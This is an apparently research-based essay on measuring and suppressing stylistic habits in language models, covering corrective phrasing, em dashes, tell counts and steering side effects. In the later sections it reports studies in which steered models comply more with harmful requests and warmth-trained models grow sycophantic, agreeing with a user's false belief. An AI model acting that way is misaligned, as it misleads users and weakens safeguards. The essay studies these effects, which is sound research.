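Cicero's device is known in classical rhetoric as epanorthosis, in which a speaker returns to a statement to strengthen, soften or withdraw it. In a July 2026 preprint, Boggia proposes measuring its "not X, but Y" forms with an Epanorthosis Index, $\text{EI}_g$, the rate ratio for a single genre $g$. Boggia argues that an edit should aim for an index of 1 in every genre, because correcting a statement this way can make an argument clearer and more honest.

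The table gives densities per 10,000 words for all seven genres in Boggia's comparison of Claude models with human writers. The prompts did not mention correction.

| Genre | Human density | Model density | Index | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
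| Informal answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

Because the models used the construction too often in oratory but too rarely in informal answers, reducing it everywhere would make the speeches more like human writing and the answers even less like it. The plain average of the seven indices is 1.2, which looks almost human. Boggia suggests averaging the absolute value of $\log \text{EI}_g$ instead, so that using the construction half as often as people counts as much as using it twice as often. With the rounded figures above, this average is 0.63, so the models are typically off by a factor of about 1.9. If an edit eliminates the construction in any genre, this average becomes infinite, because the logarithm of 0 has no finite value.

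How far a habit should be reduced also depends on the model's size. In oratory, Opus produced 46 corrections per 10,000 words and Sonnet 37, but Haiku, the smallest, produced 15, which is the human rate. Halving the rate in all three would bring their average close to the human rate but leave Haiku at half of it.

The p-values estimate how often a gap this large would appear if someone shuffled the "human" and "model" labels at random. The strict correction for seven tests lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.007, and neither result meets it. The human speakers include Lincoln and Jefferson, so a modern speech might also need a different target.

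The counting program may cause a larger error. Boggia and a second annotator checked an Italian version by hand. Of the passages it flagged in model text, 82% were real corrections, but in human text only 17% were, because people often use the same words for ordinary contrasts. If the English version made errors at the same rates, the index for oratory would be

$$\frac{33.5 \times 0.82}{14.9 \times 0.17} \approx 10.8$$

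instead of 2.2. For informal answers it would be about 0.8 instead of 0.2, and most of the undershoot would disappear. This is only an illustration. The check covered just 26 passages of model text, the calculation ignores corrections that the program missed, and Boggia did not validate the English version separately. But it shows that the human target may be much less certain than the model's score.

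### An adapter at five strengths

Boggia then tried to reduce the habit in Italian by training adapters on pairs of texts, one containing emphatic corrections and the other a plain paraphrase. In one example, "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change" becomes a statement that the speaker works as a consultant on organisational change. The paraphrase affirms what the original denies, so it is hard to remove the construction without changing the meaning.

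The first attempt used DPO on 570 pairs. The model learned to rank the plain texts higher, but on new prompts its corrections rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. DPO rewards only relative likelihood, so a model can learn the ranking without writing fewer corrections. The rise may be noise, since two later measurements of an unedited model, on different prompts, gave 75.4 and 61.4.

The second attempt used supervised fine-tuning on the plain half of 797 pairs, which Boggia had filtered for similar meaning. The training fitted a rank-32 adapter for the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B in three passes over the data. The density fell 98%, from 75.4 to 1.7. Supervised fine-tuning clearly worked better, but it also used more pairs and an adapter of twice the rank, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

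A density of 1.7 is far below the human reference rates of about 14 for oratory and 12 for argument. Boggia therefore ran the adapter at five strengths, with two prompts per genre and six texts per prompt. The table shows corrections per 10,000 words, with the ratio to the human rate in brackets for genres that have a human reference. For example, the ratio for argument without the adapter is 51.3 / 12, or about 4.3.

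| Strength k | Oratory | Argument | Promotional text | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 (4.6) | 51.3 (4.3) | 68.5 | 61.4 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 (2.4) | 38.2 (3.2) | 96.0 | 55.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 (0) | 37.5 (3.1) | 32.7 | 23.4 |
| 0.75 | 0 (0) | 12.3 (1.0) | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 14.1 | 4.7 |

No tested strength suits both oratory and argument. At 0.75, the construction appears in argument at the human rate but has already disappeared from oratory. Boggia estimates that oratory would reach the human rate at about 0.4, but linear interpolation between the tested strengths suggests that argument would still be at about three times the human rate at that strength.

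The combined figure could mislead a developer. On the same straight-line assumption, a strength of 0.66 would bring it to about 13, halfway between the two human rates. But at that strength, oratory would contain no corrections, and argument would contain nearly twice as many as human writing.

The rate for promotional text rose by 40% at a strength of 0.25 before falling, then rose again between 0.75 and 1. Boggia takes the first rise as evidence that a partly applied adapter can disturb a genre before correcting it. The rise may also be chance, because each figure for a single genre comes from only 12 texts. If those texts averaged 300 words, the 12.3 for argument would represent four or five corrections, and one or two more would change the ratio noticeably. The zeros for oratory are less likely to be chance, since at the human rate the same amount of text would contain about five corrections.

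The findings should also be treated with caution because the study has a single author, only six prompts, and no significance test on the adapter's results. The human rate for argument comes from one writer, Beccaria, and the rate for oratory from a few public-domain speeches. Applying the Italian program's error rates would raise the ratio for argument from 1.0 to about 5. Boggia read some of the edited texts and found them coherent, but did not measure content drift, meaning unintended changes in what the texts say. The experiment also did not test whether the surviving corrections were the useful ones, or whether the model could still produce the construction on request.

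The exact strengths are unlikely to carry over to another model, but the experiment makes it plausible that one adapter can leave a habit too strong in one genre and remove it entirely from another. Prompting, choosing among several drafts and rewriting also reduced the construction in Boggia's tests, without training.

### Is the human rate the right target?

The case for the human rate is that people use a construction about as often as they need it, and that readers are used to the result. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. It studies the use of "rather than" in research papers on natural language processing (NLP). The phrase appeared 0.134 times per 1,000 words in papers from 2019 and 0.993 times in papers from 2026, about seven times as often. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses without knowing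 which year each came from. One found 1.6% of the 2019 uses and 11.5% of a sample of 2026 uses annoying, while the other found none of the 2019 uses and 8.3% of the 2026 sample annoying.

The annotators also wrote the study and expected the newer uses to annoy them more. Even so, the old rate seems to have bothered them very little.

Returning to that rate would not solve the whole problem, however. If a share $a$ of uses annoys a reader and a paper has $n$ uses, the chance that it contains at least one annoying use is

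$$P = 1 - (1-a)^n$$

assuming that the uses are independent. With $a = 0.115$ and eight uses, the 2026 average, this gives 62%. (The estimate across all 2026 papers is lower, at 51%, because many have fewer than eight.) Cutting the phrase to its 2019 rate would leave about one use per paper and bring the chance down to roughly 12%. For actual 2019 papers, it was 1.1%.

The difference lies in how the newer papers use the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues had a language model rate how favourably each sentence presents each of its two alternatives, from −2 to +2. In the 2026 uses that annoyed the first annotator, the preferred alternative scored 2.21 points higher than the rejected one, compared with 0.86 points in the uses that this annotator accepted. The annoying uses were also more likely to reject a position that nobody in the field would defend. An edit that removed the annoying uses first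 would help readers more than one that reduced all uses equally.

#### Would readers prefer less?

Some evidence suggests that a construction readers have come to associate with language models may now put them off even at its old rate. Zamaraeva and colleagues had two other members of the team guess whether short passages were written by a person or a language model. Among passages from 2019 papers, one of them suspected a language model behind 41% of those with "rather than" and 21% of those without any such contrast. The other suspected 24% and 11%. These suspicions were almost certainly wrong, because the papers predate the widespread use of language models for writing.

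People also write unneeded corrections, as Peng and colleagues found in Mandarin. A model that made only the useful ones would have a rate ratio of 0.64, and might write better. The exact figure is unreliable because a language model labelled the human uses and nobody reviewed its labels. The study also did not survey readers about whether unneeded corrections bother them.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Zamaraeva and colleagues examined two public datasets in which people chose between pairs of chatbot answers. After they adjusted for length, answers containing "rather than" had 37% higher odds of winning in one dataset and 24% higher odds in the other. The winning answers may have had other merits, but these raters showed no sign of wanting the phrase used less. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that a contrast looks careful in a single answer and becomes tiresome only when repeated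 throughout a long text. If so, a developer who chose an edit's strength by asking people to compare short answers could leave the habit too strong for essays and reports.

Readers also disagree about individual sentences, so no single rate is likely to please everyone. The two annotators found 91 and 66 uses annoying, but agreed on only 19. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) similarly found that different groups of readers consistently valued different features in fiction.

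#### Which human writers?

The human rate also changes over time. A model that used "rather than" 0.993 times per 1,000 words would have a rate ratio of 7.4 against the 2019 papers and exactly 1 against the 2026 papers. Many of the 2026 authors probably wrote with a language model's help, so a recent baseline can make a model's habit look normal. An old baseline, such as Lincoln's speeches, might impose the style of another period.

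For most genres, the best available baseline is human writing from shortly before chatbots became common. We don't know whether models should use fewer corrections than that, because none of these studies gave readers the same text with different numbers of corrections. A rate ratio of 0.6 could be an improvement if the removed corrections weren't needed and the model still produced the construction when a user asked for it. Even a ratio of 1 could be too low if the edit also removed corrections that were needed.

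## What happened when developers cut well-known habits in released models?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and em dashes almost disappeared from the models' writing between the two releases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also released in September, uses few em dashes too. These comparisons isolate the effect of an edit less well than a test of one model before and after it, because a new release differs from its predecessor in many ways. But they cover current models in everyday use.

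### Em dashes in chat and in articles

Arena runs a site where users compare answers from different chatbots and vote for the better one. It compared answers that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 gave there in August and September at a high reasoning setting. Arena published the results on X, and IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, reported the main figures.

| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
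| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 | −95% |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 | −73% |
| Words per sentence | 12.14 | 10.03 | −17% |
| Words per answer | 453 | 481 | +6% |

Answers from Opus 5 contained about seven em dashes on average, while Opus 5.5 uses about two em dashes per five answers. Hedging words such as "perhaps" and "probably" became much more common, according to menow.fr, a French technology site.

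Arena judged that 10 of its 12 measures moved in the right direction, but the reported figures include no human rate for comparison. The two models also answered different questions, because the prompts came from users. Arena published its results four days after Opus 5.5 came out, so some of the prompts may be typical of people trying a new model.

Opus 5.5 may mostly write full stops where Opus 5 wrote em dashes and semicolons. Per 1,000 words, it used 14.4 fewer em dashes and 4.5 fewer semicolons, or 18.9 fewer marks in total. The fall in semicolons suggests that it didn't simply replace em dashes with semicolons. It also wrote about 100 sentences per 1,000 words, compared with 82 for Opus 5, and the 17 or so extra sentences nearly match the missing marks. The match could be a coincidence, though, because dashes often come in pairs around an aside, and commas, colons or brackets may have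 replaced some of them.

*AI Tells* (2026), a study by the digital marketing agency Graphite, found an even larger fall in em dashes, 99%, but from a much lower starting point. Franzen reports Graphite's rates as 2.92 per 1,000 words for Opus 5 and 0.015 for Opus 5.5.

Genre probably explains most of the difference between the two sets of rates. Arena's users put questions to a chatbot, whereas Graphite asked the models for articles, and Claude models seem to use more em dashes in conversation than in articles. *Which AI Models Are Addicted to Em Dashes?* describes a test in which Mike Chambers gave 27 models the same five conversational prompts. Claude models from version 4.5 onwards produced 10 to 13 em dashes per 1,000 words. The test was small, but its result is much closer to Arena's 15.2 than to Graphite's 2.92. Graphite's practice of counting double hyphens as em dashes can't explain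 its lower rates, because it can only raise them.

The drop in em dashes has a different meaning in articles than in chat. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), the September edition of the study, found that Opus 5 already used em dashes about as often as human writers in Graphite's articles, with a rate ratio close to 1. For Opus 5.5 the ratio is about 0.005, or one em dash in roughly 67,000 words. The change therefore almost eliminated em dashes from articles, where the earlier rate was about right, though the chat rate of 15.2 may well have been too high. Boggia's adapter had a similarly uneven effect on emphatic corrections.

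### What Graphite's count of habits measures

Graphite collected human articles on 9,974 topics, all published before the release of ChatGPT, and had ten models write an article on each topic. Every model received the same prompt, which did not ask it to imitate human authors or avoid known habits. Graphite then looked for three types of pattern: single words, phrases of two or three words, and "frames", which contain gaps of up to three words, such as "why _ matters". It calls a pattern a "tell" if the pattern passes a minimum frequency and a model uses it at least twice as often as the human writers.

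By this definition, Opus 5.5 has 2,548 tells, only 4% fewer than the 2,666 that Graphite found in Opus 5. "This matters" appears at 116 times the human rate, "is more than a _ it" at 98 times and "rather than simply" at 32 times. Earlier models had more tells, with 3,746 in Opus 4 and 3,059 in Opus 4.6.

Removing em dashes could not have lowered the number of tells, because Graphite's total covers words and word patterns, not punctuation. Even if it had included punctuation, em dashes would not have counted as a tell, because Opus 5 used them at about the human rate in these articles. The gap between the 99% and the 4% is therefore not evidence that removing em dashes barely helped.

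The total also doesn't measure how strong each habit is. A phrase that falls from 100 times the human rate to 3 times still counts as a tell, while one that falls from 2.1 times to 1.9 no longer counts. Several tells can belong to one habit, as "this matters", "why _ matters" and "matters most" probably do. The total also leaves out patterns that a model hardly ever uses, so it can't show over-correction.

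It is also hard to know what a good total would be. A model's favourite phrases recur in all of its articles, while each human writer's favourites average out across thousands of articles by different people. A single person who wrote on all 9,974 topics would presumably have many tells too. A count for one prolific human author would make the total of 2,548 easier to interpret.

Graphite's measure of overall word choice improved more. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two collections of text use every word equally often. If $P(w)$ is a word's share of the model's text, $Q(w)$ its share of the human text and $M(w)$ the average of the two,

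$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

The divergence fell 19%, from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. Thousands of tells could remain despite this drop because common words account for most of the divergence. Suppose a model uses a word once in 10,000 words and people use it once in a million. The model overuses it a hundredfold, but the word adds less than 0.0001 to the divergence.

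Graphite also measured "mannered prose", Anthropic's term for metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. According to Clubic, a French technology site, Claude Opus 5 gave articles on 1,000 of the topics a score from 0 to 100, with their authorship hidden. The average score fell from 16.75 for Opus 5 to 10.57 for Opus 5.5, compared with 6.65 for human writers.

The judge, Opus 5, could favour prose that resembles its own even with the source hidden, and two of the writers are Claude models. There is no obvious sign of that bias here, since Opus 5 gave its own articles a worse average than those of Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. But the scores for ornate writing still come from one model, and nobody has reported checking them against human readers. The em dash and tell counts don't depend on this judge.

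Clubic also repeats Gizmodo's warning to treat the results with caution because Graphite is a marketing agency. An agency gains publicity from a striking number, and its choice of human articles and thresholds affects the totals. But Graphite has published its articles and counts, so other researchers can repeat the analysis with a different threshold. Arena also found the fall in em dashes independently, which makes it the best-supported result for Opus 5.5.

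### GPT-6 Astra

Druck found that Astra used em dashes 88% less often than human writers (a rate ratio of 0.12). Graphite's October update adds that this is 95% below GPT-5's rate, which would put GPT-5 at about 2.4 times the human rate. Between the two models, the rate in articles therefore fell from above the human level to far below it. Astra also used a group of other well-known tells, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than human writers.

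Astra uses what Druck calls corrective framing, such as "rather than" and "not just", about 12 times as often as human writers. It also qualifies its claims heavily. Clubic reports that "does not establish" appears 275 times as often in Astra's articles as in those of Opus 5.5.

Corrective framing may be harder to reduce than the em dash. An em dash is a single character that a program can count exactly, but a correction can take many forms and is sometimes useful. OpenAI may also have paid more attention to the em dash because the public did. The measurements are consistent with either explanation.

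Druck found about 3,700 tells in Astra, slightly more than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45% of the tells found across the two models were common to both. If each has about 3,700, they share roughly 2,300, and about 1,400 of Astra's are new. For example, Astra uses "need not" 17 times as often as Sol, while Sol uses "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra. Some of the new tells may have changed very little, since a phrase that goes from 1.9 to 2.1 times the human rate counts as new. Astra's overall word choice is slightly further from human writing than Sol's, with a divergence of 0.109 compared with 0.101.

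Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also uses em dashes much less often than human writers do, but it uses intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "highly" 13 times as often. The newest model in the study from each of the three companies therefore underuses the em dash. Readers may be slow to notice this change. For example, Druck told Franzen about a presenter who stopped to explain that a person had put the em dash on a slide.

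### Substitution, or habits that were there before?

Clubic reports that AJ Dellinger, who wrote the Gizmodo article, compares the situation to whack-a-mole, in which other faults appear whenever a developer fixes a visible one. That would be substitution, but the remaining habits may also have been just as common before, and people notice them now because the em dashes are gone.

Comparing two versions of a model can rule out the second explanation for a particular phrase. Opus 5.5 uses "can help you" 8 times as often as Opus 5 did, and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often, so both phrases have become more common. It is less clear whether "This matters" is new, because the figure of 116 compares Opus 5.5 with human writers rather than with Opus 5.

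Even a real increase doesn't prove substitution, because something other than suppressing the first habit may have caused it. A direct swap is unlikely, since a model can't write "can help you" in place of an em dash. Anthropic also changed much more than punctuation between the two versions. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a model that handles complex work much better than Opus 5 and costs 40% less to run. Any part of the new training could have made the model sound more eager to help. It could also explain the increase in hedging, which may even be appropriate if the model now expresses its uncertainty more accurately.

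The most convincing possible example of a model swapping one habit for another comes from code comments. In the blog post *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, a developer searched logs of coding sessions and found that Opus 5 wrote double hyphens in comments where Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, wrote em dashes. In one session, the developer had switched from Fable to Opus 5 partway through and changed nothing else. The two marks serve the same purpose, so anyone who searched only for em dashes would have wrongly concluded that the habit was gone. But the evidence comes from one person's logs, and it doesn't show that anyone had tried to suppress the em dash in Opus 5.

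A controlled comparison would need three models: the older version, a new version trained without trying to reduce em dashes, and a new version trained the same way but with em dashes suppressed. The table shows how the results would differ, using invented rates of "can help you" per 100,000 words.

| Explanation | Older model | New model, no suppression | New model, suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
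| The habit was already there | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Another change in training caused it | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Substitution | 2 | 2 | 16 |

All three models would answer the same prompts, and the researchers would count every pattern rather than only those on a fixed list. They would also have to repeat the training with several random seeds. Graphite's comparison of Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 provides only the first and last columns, so it can't distinguish the bottom two rows.

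If the suppression came from an adapter, the researchers could also run the adapter at several strengths. A substitute habit should generally become more common as em dashes become rarer. They could also stop a text just before the unsuppressed model writes an em dash and have the suppressed model continue from there. Only Anthropic and OpenAI can run these tests on their own models, but anyone with enough computing power could run them on an open model.

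### What the developers have said

Anthropic describes the change in Opus 5.5 as better writing, saying the model is easier to understand, puts key information earlier and follows writing instructions more closely, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), Anthropic also claims that Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 write more clearly than the previous generation. These statements suggest that Anthropic worked on style deliberately, but they describe the intended result and not the method.

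AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model, which describes how the model was trained and tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released three weeks before Opus 5.5, covers post-training in general terms. It mentions fine-tuning the model to act according to the values in Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The table of contents lists sections on cybersecurity, alignment and model welfare, but none on writing style.

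Druck suspects that developers test for well-known habits and try to remove them. He told Franzen, "My guess is they have sort of targeted evals", but he can't confirm this from his data. Filtered fine-tuning examples, a penalty during reinforcement learning and a direct edit to the weights could each produce the same fall in em dashes.

The cause of the changes in Opus 5.5 and Astra does not appear to be public. Neither company seems to have published an account of editing a released model's weights to change its style, or of over-correcting a habit. OpenAI's account of the goblins covers only earlier models.

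Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic intended Opus 5.5 to use almost no em dashes in articles, but they can check whether the model still uses them when someone asks for them or gives it a text full of them to continue. Anthropic's claim about writing instructions suggests that it would, but neither Arena's figures nor Graphite's single fixed prompt tests this.

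## Why does suppressing one habit change unrelated behaviour?

The extra hedging in Opus 5.5 may be unrelated to its missing em dashes. But when researchers edit a model themselves, they often find spillover, a change in behaviour that the edit was not meant to affect. At least four mechanisms can cause it. The direction for a habit can overlap with directions for other behaviour, and the texts used to build the edit can differ in more ways than the habit. A large edit can push activations outside their usual range. Training on narrow data can also shift a model's general character.

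### Overlapping directions

A model represents more concepts than its activations have numbers, so it can't give every concept a direction at right angles to all the others. Suppose a later layer detects formality by measuring how far the activation $h$ lies along a direction $u$. Call this measurement, $u\cdot h$, the reading. Projecting out a habit's direction $r$ replaces $h$ with $h - r\,(r\cdot h)$, so the reading becomes

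$$u\cdot h' = u\cdot h - (r\cdot h)(u\cdot r)$$

The last term is the spillover. It is the amount of the habit in the activation, $r\cdot h$, multiplied by the overlap between the two directions, $u\cdot r$.

In the earlier projection example, $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$. If the formality direction is $u = (1, 0)$, the formality reading starts at 2. The amount of the habit is 2 and the overlap between $u$ and $r$ is 0.6, so the edit lowers the reading to 2 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8. An edit aimed only at the habit has removed 60% of the formality signal. If $u$ were (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to $r$, the reading would be 1 both before and after the edit.

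Removing only 30% of the habit's direction reduces the spillover to 30% of what full removal would cause, which leaves the reading at 1.64. Adding a fixed vector $k\,v$ instead changes the reading by $k\,(u\cdot v)$ at every token.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tested this explanation by removing possible sources of overlap. Steering three open models along traits such as self-awareness made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. Removing one learned direction from each steering vector largely reversed that increase and kept most of the intended effect. Removing the direction usually associated with refusal helped much less, so a developer can't assume that the most obvious overlap is the main cause.

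### A table of side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured spillover across 67 behaviours, which included asking clarifying questions, using analogies, writing punchy copy and detecting harmful intent. They steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using vectors built from about 50 pairs of prompts per behaviour. They then constructed what they call a cross-effect matrix:

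1. Keep the vectors that reliably change their own behaviour.
2. For each vector, find the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, at which the text stays sound.
3. Have the model answer 96 prompts at five strengths in that range, with four answers at each. The prompts cover six settings, including coding, emotional support and creative writing.
4. Have a separate model, Gemma 4 31B, score every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always from 1 to 4.
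5. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength increases. The average slope, $M_{ij}$, is the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$.

To put the effects on a common scale, Ong and colleagues multiplied each slope by the width $w_i$ of the range of strengths:

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i\,M_{ij}$$

If a score rises by 5 points per unit of strength and the range is 0.08 wide, $\Delta$ is 0.4 points. Reversing the sign of the same entry gives the effect of suppression, as long as the effect is roughly linear. Ong and colleagues found only slight curvature.

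The procedure required about 128,000 answers per model. In the table, a side effect is a change that remained statistically significant after correction for the thousands of pairs tested.

| Measure | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours with a working vector | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Tested pairs with a side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Average side effects per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
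| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pairs with opposite effects on each other | 39 | 95 | 53 |

Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so these effects depend on the direction in which the model is steered. The number of other behaviours affected also varied with the behaviour being steered. On Gemma 3 4B, steering initiative (offering suggestions the user didn't ask for) affected 36 other behaviours, but steering the detection of harmful intent affected only 9.

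About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which a vector made answers more elaborate or more terse. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B towards minimal answers lowered its score for giving examples by 0.92 points and its score for initiative by 0.90. Roughly half of the side effects stayed much the same after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern. Length alone explained at most 19% of the variation, so a developer who watches only for changes in length would miss many side effects.

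These results cover broad styles such as brevity and punchiness, but none of the 67 behaviours is a phrase or a punctuation mark. The matrix also doesn't establish what causes the effects, since a vector may both carry extra traits from its prompt pairs and overlap with other directions. The scores also depend on a language model. A second model largely agreed with the first, but when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the scores, agreement met the researchers' own standard for only four.

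### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

Developers sometimes check for spillover by computing the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. This similarity is the same in both directions, but the side effects often differ. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, whereas steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18 to 26% had opposite effects in the two directions. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 1 to 19% of the variation in side effects, depending on the model, and the best of five variants reached 23%.

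This is consistent with the overlap formula because $u$ is the direction a later layer uses to detect a behaviour, which can differ from the direction that best produces it. Suppose the steering vectors for behaviours A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have similarity 0. If the model detects A along (1, −0.3) and B along (0.5, 1), steering A raises the reading for B by 0.5, while steering B lowers the reading for A by 0.3. The layers in between can change the result further.

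Ong and colleagues used this distinction to forecast side effects from ordinary, unsteered answers. For each behaviour, they trained a probe, a direction $p_j$ that recovers the judge's score from the activations at a later layer. They also fitted a matrix $T$ that predicts those activations from the ones at the layer where they add the vector. The forecast is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = p_j\cdot(T v_i)$$

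They tested the method on behaviours they had not used to tune it. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction of the change right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50 to 58% of the time. Plain cosine similarity was right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time on its own top tenth, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

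The forecast was more clearly useful for ranking the side effects of a new vector. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured ones, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Repeating the measurement would give 0.83 to 0.91, so much of the pattern remains unpredicted. The tenth of effects that the forecast flagged also included only about a fifth of the largest ones. Knowing which behaviours are generally easy to disturb was a better way to find the largest effects, but it requires an already measured matrix. A developer could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but would still have to run the tests.

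Ong and colleagues also found that a vector with little similarity to the refusal direction was no safer. Li and Kasneci cite earlier work in which that similarity did predict how much safety a model lost under attack. The studies measured different things, since Ong and colleagues scored answers to borderline requests and did not test deliberate attacks.

Some spillover comes from the style itself and would occur with any method. A short answer, for example, has less room to show expertise. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) changed only the prompt, asking three models to adopt one of 12 styles. They then used one of the three, Qwen3 8B, to compare each answer with a neutral one. Answers from models told to be concise were rated more expert in only 25.6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

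Cho and colleagues then tried to restore the lost expertise in Llama 3 8B by adding a steering vector for it. The concise answers went from winning 28% of comparisons on expertise to winning 66%, but their wins on conciseness fell from 81% to 37%. For these two styles, restoring expertise largely undid the original edit.

### Contrast texts that differ in more than the habit

Spillover can also come from the texts a developer uses to build the edit. In the earlier steering example, texts with a style averaged (4, 5) and plain texts averaged (1, 1), which gave the vector (3, 4). Suppose the second number tracks the length of the answer, and the plain texts are shorter. Subtracting the vector then lowers the style by 3 and the length by 4. If the plain texts were as long as the others, they would average (1, 5) and the vector would be (3, 0).

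Weight vectors can also pick up unrelated behaviour when the pairs used to build them differ in more than the target habit. Better pairs can fix this, but they can't remove an overlap between behaviours that already exists inside the model. A developer can therefore test for confounded data by rebuilding the vector from pairs matched for length, tone and topic. If the unrelated behaviour no longer changes, the old pairs were responsible.

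Matching is hard for style because a rewrite rarely changes only one thing. Removing "not X, but Y" usually shortens a sentence and sometimes changes its meaning, as when Boggia's paraphrase asserted what the original had denied. Replacing enthusiastic phrases with plain ones also makes a text colder.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that models trained to sound warm were more likely to produce harmful output. The cause could be warmth itself or the way the training conversations were built. Their alternative training data pair disagreeable users with warm, calming replies, so a warm reply no longer implies an agreeable user.

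### Does a warmer style make a model less accurate?

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) tested whether changing a model's style affects its accuracy. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to make the 3,667 responses in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations warmer without changing their meaning or factual accuracy. The rewrites used more empathy, informal wording and validating language. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on these rewrites and asked the original and warm versions the same factual questions.

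| Test | Increase in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

On plain questions, the warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average, a large increase given that the original models' rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tests. This average is below the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model replies, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

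Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals in arithmetic and on MMLU, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. This appears to differ from Cheung and Yang's result, but the two studies used different tests and training data. The warm models' answers were shorter (734 characters versus 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors to 6.99 points.

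A control experiment trained three of the models on the same conversations used for the warm models, rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The changes in error rate ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. Fine-tuning on a new style therefore does not by itself lower accuracy.

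This is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove gushing phrases, because training a model to sound cold is close to suppressing them. Removing other habits may not be as harmless. The warm and cold texts may also have differed in ways other than warmth, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge.

The experiment shows that a style edit can change accuracy, but not why. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth often goes with avoiding contradiction in human writing, so a model trained on it may connect the two. Raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness during earlier training. The rewritten answers could have contributed too, because validating a user's feelings is close to validating their beliefs. The researchers checked a sample of 50 rewrites against the originals.

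Asking for warmth in a prompt also lowered accuracy, though less consistently. This suggests that some of the connection existed before the fine-tuning.

### Edits that are too large

The overlap formula describes how a reading changes at one layer. Later layers often respond to readings in a nonlinear way, so a moderate change can have a large effect. Suppose a component outputs the formality reading minus 1, or zero if the reading is below 1. In the earlier example, the reading starts at 2, so the component outputs 1. Removing half of the habit's direction lowers the reading to 1.4 and the output to 0.4. Removing all of it lowers the reading to 0.8 and the output to zero. Thresholds like this could help explain why Bhandari and Wade's models gave gradually shorter answers and then returned nothing.

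Xu and colleagues proposed that a larger shift can also push activations outside their normal region. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves a related result. If someone adds a random vector to a model's activations, the probability that the result exactly matches the activations from any ordinary prompt is zero. This extends to trained models under realistic conditions. But because the result concerns only exact matches, it applies to tiny, harmless shifts as well as ruinous ones, so it doesn't show how large a shift a developer can safely make.

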